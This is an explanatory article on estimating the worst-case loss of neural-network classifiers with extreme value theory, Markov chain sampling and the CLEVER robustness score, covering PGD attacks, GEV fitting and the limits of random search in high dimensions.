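# Estimating the tail of a model's loss distribution to find worst-case adversarial inputs

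## Adversarial inputs, largest values and Markov chains

Machine-learning models fail much more badly on some inputs than on others, and the inputs that cause the worst failures are usually rare. An adversarial input is one chosen to make a model fail, often by slightly changing an ordinary input. For example, pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier put a photograph in the wrong class. One family of methods for finding such inputs, or for judging how bad they could get, uses extreme value theory, which is also used to study floods and storms. These methods treat the model's error on a randomly drawn input as a random quantity and fit a distribution to the largest errors so far. They use this distribution either to estimate errors larger than any yet observed or to guide a search towards them. The search is often a Markov chain, a random walk in which each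 step depends only on the current position. The methods therefore draw on research into attacks on neural networks, on extreme value theory and on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which developed separately.

### Loss, the allowed region and gradient attacks

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on one input, and a larger loss is worse. For classifiers, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. Below, $L(x)$ is the loss of a fixed model on input $x$.

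An attacker with complete freedom could simply swap the picture for a different one, so researchers limit the size of the change. Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, give the standard formulation. Starting from an ordinary input $x$ with a known correct label, the attacker looks for an input $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that the model labels wrongly, and in practice does so by maximising the loss:

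$$x'^{*} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; L(x').$$

For images, distance often means the largest change to any single pixel. The allowed region is then a small cube around $x$, in which each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the cube has 784 dimensions.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search this region. Despite the name, an attacker uses it to climb. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls the result back into the allowed region if it has strayed outside:

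$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x^{t})\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the pulling back. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the region and repeats the climb from several others.

Any such climb uses only the slope at the current point, so it stops at a local maximum, a point with a higher loss than everything close by, even if a much higher peak lies elsewhere in the region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much this matters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. For each of five examples, they started PGD from 100,000 random points. The climbs ended at many separate local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the cube. The loss dipped along the line between two of these maxima, though it stayed well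 above the loss at a random point. Yet the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They also conceded that the experiment could not rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss. If only one starting point in a billion led to such a peak, 100,000 restarts would almost certainly miss it.

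Drawing random points from the region avoids getting stuck at local maxima but has a worse problem, which is that the draws can all fall far short of the largest loss. Suppose the loss is linear across the cube, with a slope of magnitude $g$ in each of $d$ pixels. The worst change moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction and raises the loss by $dg\varepsilon$. In a uniformly random change, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only $g\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The worst case is $\sqrt{3d}$ standard deviations above the average, or about 87 for 2,500 pixels. No feasible number of draws would come near it.

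Published results for real and idealised classifiers also suggest that random changes to an input are much less likely to cause errors than adversarial changes of the same size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions that tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change that defeats it. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, for a point close to a locally flat boundary between classes, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Random draws describe the bulk of the loss distribution well but give only indirect evidence about its top. Extreme value theory is used in the hope that this evidence is enough to estimate the largest losses.

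### The distribution of the largest value

Extreme value theory grew out of problems in which the available records cover less time than the period of interest. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives the example of engineers who have 200 years of wind speeds for New York and need to estimate the wind speed that a skyscraper will meet about once in 1,000 years.

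The central result is the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. This maximum tends to increase with $n$, so comparing maxima for different $n$ requires shifting and rescaling them. If the shifted and rescaled maximum converges to a non-trivial distribution as $n$ grows, that limit belongs to a single family, whatever the original distribution. The theorem resembles the central limit theorem for averages but is weaker, because it doesn't guarantee that such a limit exists. For example, there is no such limit when each draw is the number of coin tosses up to the first head.

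The family is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Under it, the probability that the maximum is at most $x$ is

$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

wherever the inner bracket is positive. The location $\mu$ sets where the maxima lie and the scale $\sigma$ how widely they spread. When the shape $\xi$ is zero the formula becomes $\exp\{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma}\}$, the Gumbel distribution.

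The shape $\xi$ matters most because it describes the tail, the part of the original distribution that holds its rarest and largest values. A negative $\xi$ means that the draws have a ceiling. The fitted ceiling, or endpoint, is $\mu-\sigma/\xi$, where the bracket reaches zero. With $\xi=0$ the tail thins out roughly exponentially, as it does for exponential and normal draws. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail with no finite ceiling, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as a power of $x$. A continuous loss on a closed, bounded region has a finite maximum, so its true shape cannot be positive, although a fit to a limited number of draws may well give a positive $\xi$.

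Exponential draws make the theorem concrete, and Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, work through the case. One draw is at most $w$ with probability $1-e^{-w}$. The largest of $n$ independent draws is at most $w$ exactly when all of them are, which has probability $(1-e^{-w})^n$. Now measure the maximum from the moving point $\ln n$ by writing $w=\ln n+z$. The probability becomes

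$$\left(1-\frac{e^{-z}}{n}\right)^{n} \longrightarrow\; \exp\left(-e^{-z}\right)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

which is the Gumbel distribution with location $\ln n$ and scale 1. The maximum creeps upwards with the logarithm of the number of draws, so ten times as many draws add only about 2.3 to it, while its spread stays the same.

Other distributions behave very differently. Pruszczyk and Schehr take the typical maximum of $n$ draws to be about the level that one draw in $n$ exceeds on average. This rule gives the following values for four familiar distributions.

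| Distribution of one draw | Shape ξ | Typical largest of 1,000 | Typical largest of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | −1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Standard normal | 0 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential | 0 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 318 | 318,310 |

A correct limit law can still describe a finite sample poorly. In the normal row, the large-$n$ formula for the typical maximum is $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which gives 3.7 for 1,000 draws, while the correct figure is 3.1. Pruszczyk and Schehr note that such finite-sample corrections are particularly large for normal draws.

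### Block maxima and exceedances

There are two ways to fit the tail. The first, the block-maxima method, applies the theorem directly. It divides the draws into blocks of $n$, keeps the largest value of each block, and fits $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to those maxima by maximum likelihood. A block maximum is below $x$ only if every draw in the block is, so the level that a single draw exceeds once in a million is the $x$ at which $G(x)=(1-10^{-6})^n$. This level can be estimated even from far fewer than a million draws. The block size is hard to choose because, as *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025) explains, short blocks leave the maxima far from their limiting distribution and long ones discard most of the data.

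The alternative, peaks over threshold, keeps every draw above some high level $t$ and models the amount by which it exceeds $t$. For a high enough threshold these excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(X>t+x \mid X>t) \approx \left(1+\xi\,\frac{x}{\sigma_t}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The shape $\xi$ is the same as in the GEV distribution, but the scale $\sigma_t$ depends on the threshold. For exponential draws, the excess over any threshold is exactly exponential.

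Specialists have tended to prefer thresholds because the block maxima method discards one of two very large values that fall in the same block. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, compared the theory for both methods and found that neither is better in general. Which method converges faster depends on the distribution behind the data, and when they converge equally fast, block maxima typically give estimates with less variance and more bias. Bücher and Zhou also report that, with either method, maximum likelihood converges to the correct shape only when $\xi>-1$, and the usual normal error bars need $\xi>-1/2$. A loss distribution that ends abruptly at its maximum, as the uniform distribution does, meets neither condition.

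Blanchet and Murthy say that extrapolation in general rests on assumptions that are difficult or impossible to verify. In one of their numerical examples, the direct method severely underestimates the extreme level it is meant to find. One of those assumptions is independence. In a dependent sequence, large values tend to cluster, which slows the growth of the maximum. Statisticians summarise this effect with the extremal index, a number between 0 and 1.

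### Sampling by a random walk

Uniform draws seldom land on high losses, so it would be better to draw inputs from a distribution that favours them, for example one whose density at $x$ is proportional to $e^{L(x)}$. Running the model at $x$ is enough to compute this density up to a constant factor, but computing the constant would mean integrating over the whole region, and drawing from such a distribution directly is usually infeasible. MCMC instead uses a random walk whose long-run visits follow the desired distribution, called the target $\pi$. According to the history in *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), Nicholas Metropolis and his collaborators introduced the idea in 1953 for a calculation in physics, and Wilfred Keith Hastings generalised it in 1970.

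The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, as Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, lay it out, repeats three steps.

1. From the current point $x$, draw a candidate $y$ from a proposal distribution $q(x,y)$, for example a small random displacement of $x$.
2. Compute the acceptance ratio
$$r=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(x)}\cdot\frac{q(y,x)}{q(x,y)}$$
and take as the acceptance probability $\alpha(x,y)$ either $r$ or 1, whichever is smaller.
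3. Move to $y$ with probability $\alpha(x,y)$. Otherwise stay at $x$ and count $x$ once more.

The acceptance probability depends on the target density only through a ratio, so the unknown constant cancels. The $q$ terms correct for asymmetric proposals, and they cancel too when proposing $y$ from $x$ is as likely as proposing $x$ from $y$. In that case, the chain accepts every proposed step to a higher density and only some of the steps to a lower one. Accepting some downward steps distinguishes the chain from PGD and gives it some chance of leaving a local maximum.

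A toy target with seven positions in a row, weighted 10, 100, 10, 1, 20, 200 and 20, shows the mechanism. The weights peak at position 2, fall to a valley at position 4 and reach a peak twice as high at position 6. At each step the chain proposes the left or right neighbour with equal probability, and a proposal beyond either end fails. At position 2, both neighbours have a tenth of the weight, so the chain accepts a proposed move with probability 0.1. At position 3, it always accepts a move back to 2 and accepts a move into the valley with probability 0.1.

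These rules give the right long-run frequencies because of a property known as detailed balance:

$$\pi(x)\,P(x\to y)=\pi(y)\,P(y\to x),$$

where $P$ is the probability of actually making the move. Between positions 2 and 3 the left side is $100\times\tfrac12\times0.1=5$ and the right side is $10\times\tfrac12\times1=5$. The traffic in the two directions is equal, and the same holds for every other pair. Once the position of the chain follows $\pi$, a further step therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. The general proof is equally short: multiplying out $\pi(x)\,q(x,y)\,\alpha(x,y)$ gives the smaller of $\pi(x)q(x,y)$ and $\pi(y)q(y,x)$, an expression that is the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. The argument takes for granted that the target and the proposal rule stay fixed while the chain runs.

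Detailed balance concerns a chain's long-run behaviour, but the early part of the chain depends on where it starts. A chain that starts at position 2 visits the left-hand peak far too often at first, although in the long run it should spend two thirds of its time on positions 5 to 7. The usual remedy is to discard an early stretch of the chain, called the burn-in. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, explain that the burn-in phase reduces the bias from the chain's initial position, and the phase after it reduces the variance of the estimate. As a starting point, they suggest giving about half of each run to burn-in, freezing any automatic tuning of the sampler when burn-in ends, and running at least three chains from different positions to see whether they agree.

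The burn-in length needed depends on mixing, the speed at which the influence of the starting point fades and the chain covers its target. In the toy example, the walk from the left peak to the right one takes about 520 steps on average, so dropping the first thousand positions removes most of the bias. Lowering the weight of the valley from 1 to 0.01 barely changes the target, since the valley held under 0.3 per cent of it, but the average crossing then takes about 48,000 steps. A chain of 5,000 steps from position 2 would most likely never reach the higher peak, and its output would show no sign of the problem.

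The same trouble is worse in large problems. *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025) shows that when a chain moves in small steps, the time it takes to cross between separate peaks typically grows exponentially with the dimension or with the distance between the peaks. Jumping straight from one peak to another would help, but it requires knowing where the peaks are, and in high dimensions even well-aimed jumps are rarely accepted. Following the gradient doesn't solve the problem either. *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (2024) points out that even with just two well-separated bell curves, a standard gradient-guided chain needs time exponential in their separation.

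The usual diagnostics can miss a chain that is stuck on one peak. *Exploring the generalizability of the optimal 0.234 acceptance rate* (2024) describes a chain that made 10 million draws from a one-dimensional target with three peaks and never left the middle one. It also warns that a chain stuck in this way can still accept 23.4 per cent of its proposals, the textbook ideal. Margossian and Gelman hold that no diagnostic can fully rule out a hidden peak, and remark that worrying about one could justify running a sampler for ever. Ordinary statistical work can tolerate this uncertainty, but in a search for worst-case inputs the hidden peak may be what the search is meant to find. This bears directly on Hu and colleagues' own attack, GEVMCMC, a chain that accepts or rejects candidates using a GEV distribution fitted to the largest losses so far.

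Importance sampling is another way to reach rare events. Sampling directly from a distribution $p$ takes about $1/p(A)$ draws to produce an event $A$ even once, so importance sampling draws from a different distribution $q$ under which $A$ is common. Each draw $x$ that lands in $A$ counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1, each miss counts as zero, and the average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of $p(A)$. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) identifies choosing a $q$ that keeps the variance low as the key design problem.

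### Three different aims

Researchers use these tools for three purposes that call for different evidence.

Finding a bad input is a search problem, and success is easy to check by running the model on the input and measuring the loss. The result holds even if the chain that found the input had not mixed, or the fitted tail that guided the chain was inaccurate. A poor fit only wastes computing time. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the attack may be weak.

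The worst input's loss is the maximum of $L$ over the allowed region. The loss at any input already found is a lower bound on this maximum. An estimate of the maximum itself, such as a fitted endpoint $\mu-\sigma/\xi$, extrapolates beyond the data, so it depends heavily on how good the fit is, whether the draws are independent, and whether any of them came near the highest peak.

Estimating how often bad inputs occur requires a distribution over inputs, which the other two aims do not. The fraction of pixel changes within a cube that make a classifier fail is a different quantity from the fraction of photographs on which it fails in use, and neither can be calculated from the size of the worst loss. Bücher and Zhou name two typical targets of extreme value statistics: levels beyond the largest observation and probabilities of events that have not yet occurred. A single fitted tail can be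 used to estimate both, but only for the distribution that produced the draws. A Markov chain that favours high losses samples from a different distribution from the original one, so its output must be corrected, for instance with importance weights, before it can be used to estimate how often bad inputs occur.

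## Estimating a function's maximum from random draws

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the three possible types of limit for rescaled maxima in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko worked out in 1943 which distributions lead to each type. For wind speeds or floods, nobody knows the shape of the tail in advance, so it has to be estimated from records. When someone evaluates a function at random points, they choose how to draw the points, so the tail of the values depends only on that choice and on the function's behaviour near its peak. The shape parameter ξ can then be derived from geometry, without any data.

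The statistician Laurens de Haan turned this observation into a method, which he presented at a conference in 1979. The abstract is De Haan (1980), *Estimation of the minimum of a function using order statistics*, and the full paper came out in 1981. According to Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas (2018), *Performance of global random search algorithms for large dimensions*, Anatoly Zhigljavsky reached the central result independently in his 1981 doctoral thesis in Leningrad. This literature works with minima, but changing the sign of the function turns every result into one about maxima.

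### How the dimension fixes the shape

Let $L^*$ be the largest loss in the allowed region, and draw points $X$ uniformly from that region. Suppose first that the maximum is a smooth peak in the interior. Close to it the loss falls off quadratically,

$$L(x)\approx L^*-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i u_i^2,$$

where $u_i$ is the displacement from the peak along the $i$-th principal axis and $\lambda_i>0$ is the curvature in that direction. The points whose loss lies within $t$ of $L^*$ form an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sqrt{2t/\lambda_i}$. All $d$ half-axes grow as $\sqrt t$, so the volume grows as $t^{d/2}$, and

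$$\Pr\left(L^*-L(X)\le t\right)\approx c\,t^{a},\qquad a=d/2.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the curvatures and on the size of the region. The power $a$ is the tail index.

The largest of $n$ independent draws falls short of $L^*$ by more than $t$ only if every draw does, which has probability $(1-ct^a)^n$. Setting $t=s/(cn)^{1/a}$ gives $(1-s^a/n)^n$, which tends to $\exp(-s^a)$. For negative $\xi$, the GEV formula is also the exponential of minus a power of the distance below the endpoint, with exponent $-1/\xi$, so $\xi=-1/a=-2/d$.

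When the maximum is at a corner of the allowed cube, the loss usually falls linearly in every direction into the cube. If $v_i\ge0$ is the distance from the $i$-th face and $g_i>0$ is the slope in that direction, the points whose loss is within $t$ of the maximum satisfy $\sum g_iv_i\le t$. They fill a simplex of volume $t^d/(d!\,g_1\cdots g_d)$, so $a=d$ and $\xi=-1/d$. If the worst input has $k$ pixels at their limits and the rest in between, the same calculation gives $a=k+(d-k)/2$. Many image classifiers use rectified linear units, which make the network linear on each of many small pieces of the input space. Cross-entropy is convex on each piece, so the maximum is at a corner of some piece, and a linear decrease is usually the better description.

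The derivation assumes that the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution, with a positive and continuous density around the maximum. It also assumes that the maximum is unique, although a few equally high peaks of the same kind would change only $c$. The loss must fall at the assumed rate in every direction from the maximum, and $n$ must be large enough for the best draws to land where that rate holds. De Haan treated uniform draws and a unique optimum, and Dorea (1987), in *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points*, gave conditions for other sampling distributions.

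Zhou and Spall (2026), in *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements*, extend the result to losses measured with random error. When the shortfall grows as the distance from the optimum to the power $\gamma$, the tail index is $a=d/\gamma$, so a flat-topped peak with $\gamma=4$ has $a=d/4$. Their algorithm measures each candidate repeatedly, averages the results, and moves only when the improvement exceeds a shrinking threshold. The limiting distribution is the same as without noise when $d>2\gamma$, but in lower dimensions the threshold limits the guaranteed speed of convergence. The number of measurements the algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

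### De Haan's confidence interval

De Haan's interval uses only the two largest values, here $M_1$ and $M_2$, and the tail index. De Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, restates it with a proof. For a maximum, the interval with confidence $1-p$ runs from $M_1$ to

$$M_1+\frac{M_1-M_2}{(1-p)^{-1/a}-1}.$$

As $n$ grows, the probability that the interval contains $L^*$ tends to $1-p$. In the limit, $cn(L^*-M_1)^a$ and $cn(L^*-M_2)^a$ behave like the first two arrival times of a Poisson process with a constant rate. Given the second arrival time, the first is uniformly distributed between 0 and that time. Dividing the first by the second cancels the unknown constant $c$ and gives $R^a$, where $R=(L^*-M_1)/(L^*-M_2)$. So $R^a$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $\Pr(R\le r)=r^a$. Since $L^*$ lies below the upper limit exactly when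 $R\le(1-p)^{1/a}$, it does so with probability $1-p$.

In two dimensions with an interior peak, $a=1$, and the 90 per cent interval extends above the record by nine times the gap between the two best values. De Carvalho tried the method on six two-dimensional test functions with known minima and averaged the interval's endpoints over 1,000 trials. For the Beale function, whose minimum is 0, the 90 per cent interval from 10,000 draws ran from −0.041 to 0.005. For the Easom function, which is flat apart from one narrow dip to −1, it ran from −2.33 to −0.33 with 10,000 draws and from −1.29 to −0.96 with 500,000. These averages show the typical width, but De Carvalho did not report how often the intervals contained the true minimum, which would have tested the confidence level.

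The dimension changes the picture completely. The following values are for an interior peak, except in the column for a corner.

| Dimension d | ξ, interior peak | ξ, corner | Factor in draws to halve the shortfall | 90% interval: multiple of the gap M₁ − M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 32 | 47 |
| 20 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 1,024 | 94 |
| 784 | −0.0026 | −0.0013 | 10¹¹⁸ | 3,720 |

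Pepelyshev and colleagues give a 20-dimensional example that illustrates the table. Restated as a maximisation, their problem is to find the largest first coordinate in a ball of radius 1, which is 1. The best two of 1,000 uniform draws were 0.644 and 0.611, and the best two of 100,000 were 0.744 and 0.739. The volume of a cap of height $t$ on this ball grows as $t^{10.5}$, so de Haan's 90 per cent interval is 0.644 to 3.9 for the smaller sample and 0.744 to 1.21 for the larger one. Both intervals contain the true maximum. But the top two values in the larger sample are within 0.005 of each other while still about 0.26 below the maximum, and someone who didn't know the theory could easily take their closeness as a sign that the search had converged.

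### What random search costs in many dimensions

In $d$ dimensions, halving a ball's radius reduces its volume by a factor of $2^d$. For $d = 784$, the smaller ball holds only about $10^{-236}$ of the original volume, so almost every uniform draw from a ball lands very near its surface, even if the function has a high peak at the centre. The same scaling controls how quickly the best draw improves as the number of draws $n$ grows. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that, near a quadratic optimum, the expected error of the best of $n$ uniform draws is at most of order $n^{-2/d}$.

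Pepelyshev and colleagues calculated how many uniform draws from a unit cube it takes to come within 0.1 of an unknown optimum with 95 per cent probability. Their formula gives about 12 billion draws in 10 dimensions and about $10^{22}$ in 20. They also considered a common compromise, in which a search draws its $j$-th point uniformly with probability $1/j$ and otherwise uses its earlier results to choose the point. In the worst case, where the earlier results never help, the guarantee for three dimensions (at 90 per cent probability) requires about $10^{238}$ points. A search that follows gradients or good earlier points can do far better on a particular function, but the function's smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

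These formulas underestimate the number of draws needed. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, compared them with direct calculations for a target placed at random in the cube. In 20 dimensions, coming within 0.9 of the target with 90 per cent probability takes about 54,000 uniform draws, but the formula gives 734. The formula assumes that the ball around the target lies inside the cube, but in high dimensions most of the ball lies outside it. Drawing from a smaller cube in the middle reduces the number to about 40,000 in this case, and from 50,000 to 700 in one 50-dimensional case. Replacing random draws with evenly spread, non-random points made almost no difference in high dimensions, as Pepelyshev and colleagues had also found.

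Statistical estimates of the maximum can improve on the best value found, but only when the tail index is known. De Haan's interval discards everything below the second-largest value, and Hall (1982), in *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution*, obtained a better estimate by using more of the top values as the sample grows. Pepelyshev, Kornikov and Zhigljavsky (2017), in *Statistical estimation in global random search algorithms in case of large dimensions*, give the optimal weights for any fixed number of top values. With two values, their formula reduces to

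$$\hat L^*=M_1+\tfrac{a}{2}\,(M_1-M_2).$$

For the ball in 20 dimensions, this gives 0.82 from the 1,000 draws and 0.77 from the 100,000. The larger sample happens to give the worse estimate, and both fall well short of 1. Using the top $k$ values reduces the mean squared error in high dimensions to roughly $1/k$ of the record's, but the error still shrinks only as $n^{-2/a}$.

Estimating the tail index from the same data multiplies the mean squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate by at least $(a-1)^2$ in large samples, according to the 2018 paper by Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas. That factor is 81 for an interior peak in 20 dimensions and about 153,000 in 784 dimensions. They conclude that estimating the optimum is "virtually impossible" when the dimension is large and the index is unknown.

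These estimates assume that some draws fall on the highest peak. *Why does Monte Carlo fail to work properly in high-dimensional optimization problems?* (2016) constructs a function for which this assumption fails. The function has a local minimum of −0.5 and a global minimum of −1, and in 15 dimensions the region leading to the global minimum holds about $10^{-15}$ of the volume. Estimates from the smallest sampled values therefore settle near −0.5. More draws would make the tail appear to fit better without moving the estimate closer to −1.

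### Reading an endpoint off a fitted distribution

A GEV fit estimates ξ and the endpoint $\mu-\sigma/\xi$ together. With $m$ block maxima, the standard error of the estimated ξ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, or about 0.1 for 100 maxima. The theoretical value for an interior peak in 784 dimensions is −0.0026, about forty times smaller than that error, and separating it from zero by two standard errors would take roughly 615,000 maxima. The endpoint is 5σ above μ if the fitted ξ is −0.2 and 100σ above it if ξ is −0.01, and there is no upper endpoint if ξ is positive. All three results are within the ordinary error of a fit to 100 maxima. A fitted ξ of zero doesn't rule out a finite endpoint either, since some distributions in the Gumbel case have one (Fraga Alves and Neves, 2013).

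The linear loss from the previous section shows how far off the estimated endpoint can be even with unlimited maxima. For 784 pixels, the loss at a random point is very nearly normal, and the true maximum lies 48.5 standard deviations above the average. The maximum is at a corner, so in theory $\xi=-1/784$. But maxima of 1,000 nearly normal draws closely follow a GEV distribution with μ = 3.1, σ = 0.30 and ξ of about −0.08, in units of the loss's standard deviation. Its endpoint is about 6.7, which is too low by a factor of seven. Fixing ξ at −1/784 and fitting the same maxima gives an endpoint of about 236, which is too high by a factor of five. Both estimates are wrong because the theory applies near the corner, and the draws never come near it.

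Low dimensions have a different problem, because there ξ can reach the limits of −1/2 and −1 at which maximum likelihood loses its guarantees. Both limits arise because ordinary likelihood theory assumes a fixed range of possible observations, while the GEV endpoint moves with all three parameters. Near the endpoint $e$, the density is proportional to $(e-x)^{a-1}$. If $a<1$, which means $\xi<-1$, the density is infinite at the endpoint. Sliding $e$ down towards the largest observation then raises the likelihood without limit, and no maximum exists. If $1<a\le2$, a local maximum can exist, but the usual error bars fail. They rest on the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, which here involves

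$$\int_0 u^{-2}\,u^{a-1}\,du,$$

with $u=e-x$, and this integral is infinite for $a\le2$, or $\xi\le-1/2$. A few observations close to the endpoint then carry most of the information about it. The estimate can converge faster than usual, but its errors do not follow the normal curve. Richard Smith's 1985 paper on non-regular likelihoods is the classic treatment, and Bücher and Segers (2016), in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, take up the GEV family specifically.

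For an interior peak, $\xi\le-1/2$ means at most four dimensions, and for a corner at most two. Likelihood theory therefore fails in the low dimensions where the endpoint is easiest to estimate, and holds only in higher dimensions, where the endpoint is out of reach. Two other methods help in low dimensions. *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods* (Hall and Wang, 1999) proposes an estimator that exists much more often than the maximum-likelihood estimate when only a few extreme values are available. De Haan's interval also avoids the likelihood. Neither method helps in high dimensions, where the 2018 robustness score estimates an endpoint from the largest gradients.

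### Choosing the block size

Splitting $N$ draws into blocks of size $n$ gives $m=N/n$ maxima, so for a fixed $N$ the standard error of ξ grows with block size as $\sqrt{n/N}$. With a million draws, the standard error is about 0.03 for blocks of 1,000 and about 0.1 for blocks of 10,000.

Larger blocks help only to the extent that they bring the block maxima into the region where the theory holds. Near a quadratic peak in two dimensions, the share of draws within $t$ of the maximum is almost exactly proportional to $t$, so the limit is already accurate for modest blocks and it is best to use many small ones. For the linear loss in 784 dimensions, increasing the block size from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the best-fitting ξ from −0.08 to −0.06 and the estimated endpoint from 6.7 to 7.9 standard deviations. Both estimates are far below the true maximum of 48.5, and no computationally feasible block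 size would bring them close.

Refitting with several block sizes is therefore an easy way to check whether the estimated endpoint has settled. If it keeps rising as the blocks grow, it has not. A stable endpoint is limited evidence that the estimate is right, because the estimate would also be stable if every block had missed the same peak. Random error can also easily hide a drift, so with 100 maxima, a change in ξ from −0.08 to −0.06 would be too small to detect.

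### Functions that vary in few directions

These estimates may be too pessimistic because they count every pixel as a dimension. If the loss responds to only 10 of 784 pixels, the values of the other 774 don't matter, and the interior-peak formula gives $\xi=-2/10$. A thousand block maxima are easily enough to distinguish −0.2 from zero, and halving the shortfall takes 32 times as many draws instead of $10^{118}$ times as many. Optimisation researchers call the number of directions along which a function varies its effective dimension, and they have developed methods that exploit it. Cartis, Massart and Otemissov (2021), in *Global optimization using random embeddings*, restrict the search to random low-dimensional subspaces and solve the smaller problem there. In their numerical tests, one variant found both the effective dimension and an approximate global minimum. *Learning the subspace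 of variation for global optimization of functions* (2024) proves global convergence for a method that learns the relevant subspace during the search. The number of rounds before its guarantee applies grows with the logarithm of the effective dimension, and the full dimension does not appear in the formula.

Low effective dimension is not enough to make uniform sampling work, however. The linear loss varies along a single direction, so its effective dimension is one, but almost no uniform draws from the cube land near the extreme of that direction. The density condition fails for the coordinate along it. Sampling uniformly along that direction would give $\xi=-1$, and the best of ten draws would fall short of the maximum by an eleventh of the range on average. Sampling therefore has to take place inside the relevant subspace, which must be known first. For an attack on an image classifier,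 that means finding a few directions in which the loss rises steeply, which gradients can help with, before fitting a tail to the losses sampled there. The fitted endpoint would estimate the highest loss in the chosen subspace, but inputs outside it could have a higher loss.

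## 2018: a robustness score from the largest gradients

The first prominent use of extreme value theory in research on adversarial inputs estimated the endpoint of a distribution of gradients, not of losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.8 proves only that the smallest harmful change is 0.8 or less, and a better attack might succeed with 0.1. The paper therefore estimated a radius around each input within which no attack can succeed, and called this estimate CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

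### A safe radius from the steepest slope

A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the largest one. Let $g(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x)$ be the margin by which the logit of the predicted class $c$ exceeds that of another class $j$. The model prefers $c$ to $j$ as long as $g$ is positive. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $g$ is the fastest rate at which $g$ can change with distance, so $|g(x)-g(y)|\le L\|x-y\|$ for any two points. Taking the original input $x_0$ and a changed input $x_0+\delta$ gives

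$$g(x_0+\delta)\;\ge\; g(x_0)-L\|\delta\|.$$

The right side is positive when $\|\delta\|<g(x_0)/L$, so no change smaller than this radius can switch the model's prediction to $j$. With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4, the radius is 0.5.

For a smooth function on a convex region, $L$ is the largest norm of the gradient $\nabla g$ in the region. The norm is the gradient's Euclidean length when the attacker's change is measured by Euclidean distance, and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries when it is measured by the largest change to any pixel. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko proved a bound of this kind in 2017, but had a formula for $L$ only for networks with one hidden layer. Weng and colleagues gave a simpler proof and extended it to networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose gradient jumps at some points.

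The steepest slope anywhere in the input space would give a needlessly small radius, so CLEVER uses only the slopes within a ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$. The constant $L$ may not hold outside that ball, so the score is the smaller of $g(x_0)/L$ and $R$. The algorithm repeats the calculation for each wrong class and keeps the smallest result. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library that includes both the single-class and all-class versions.

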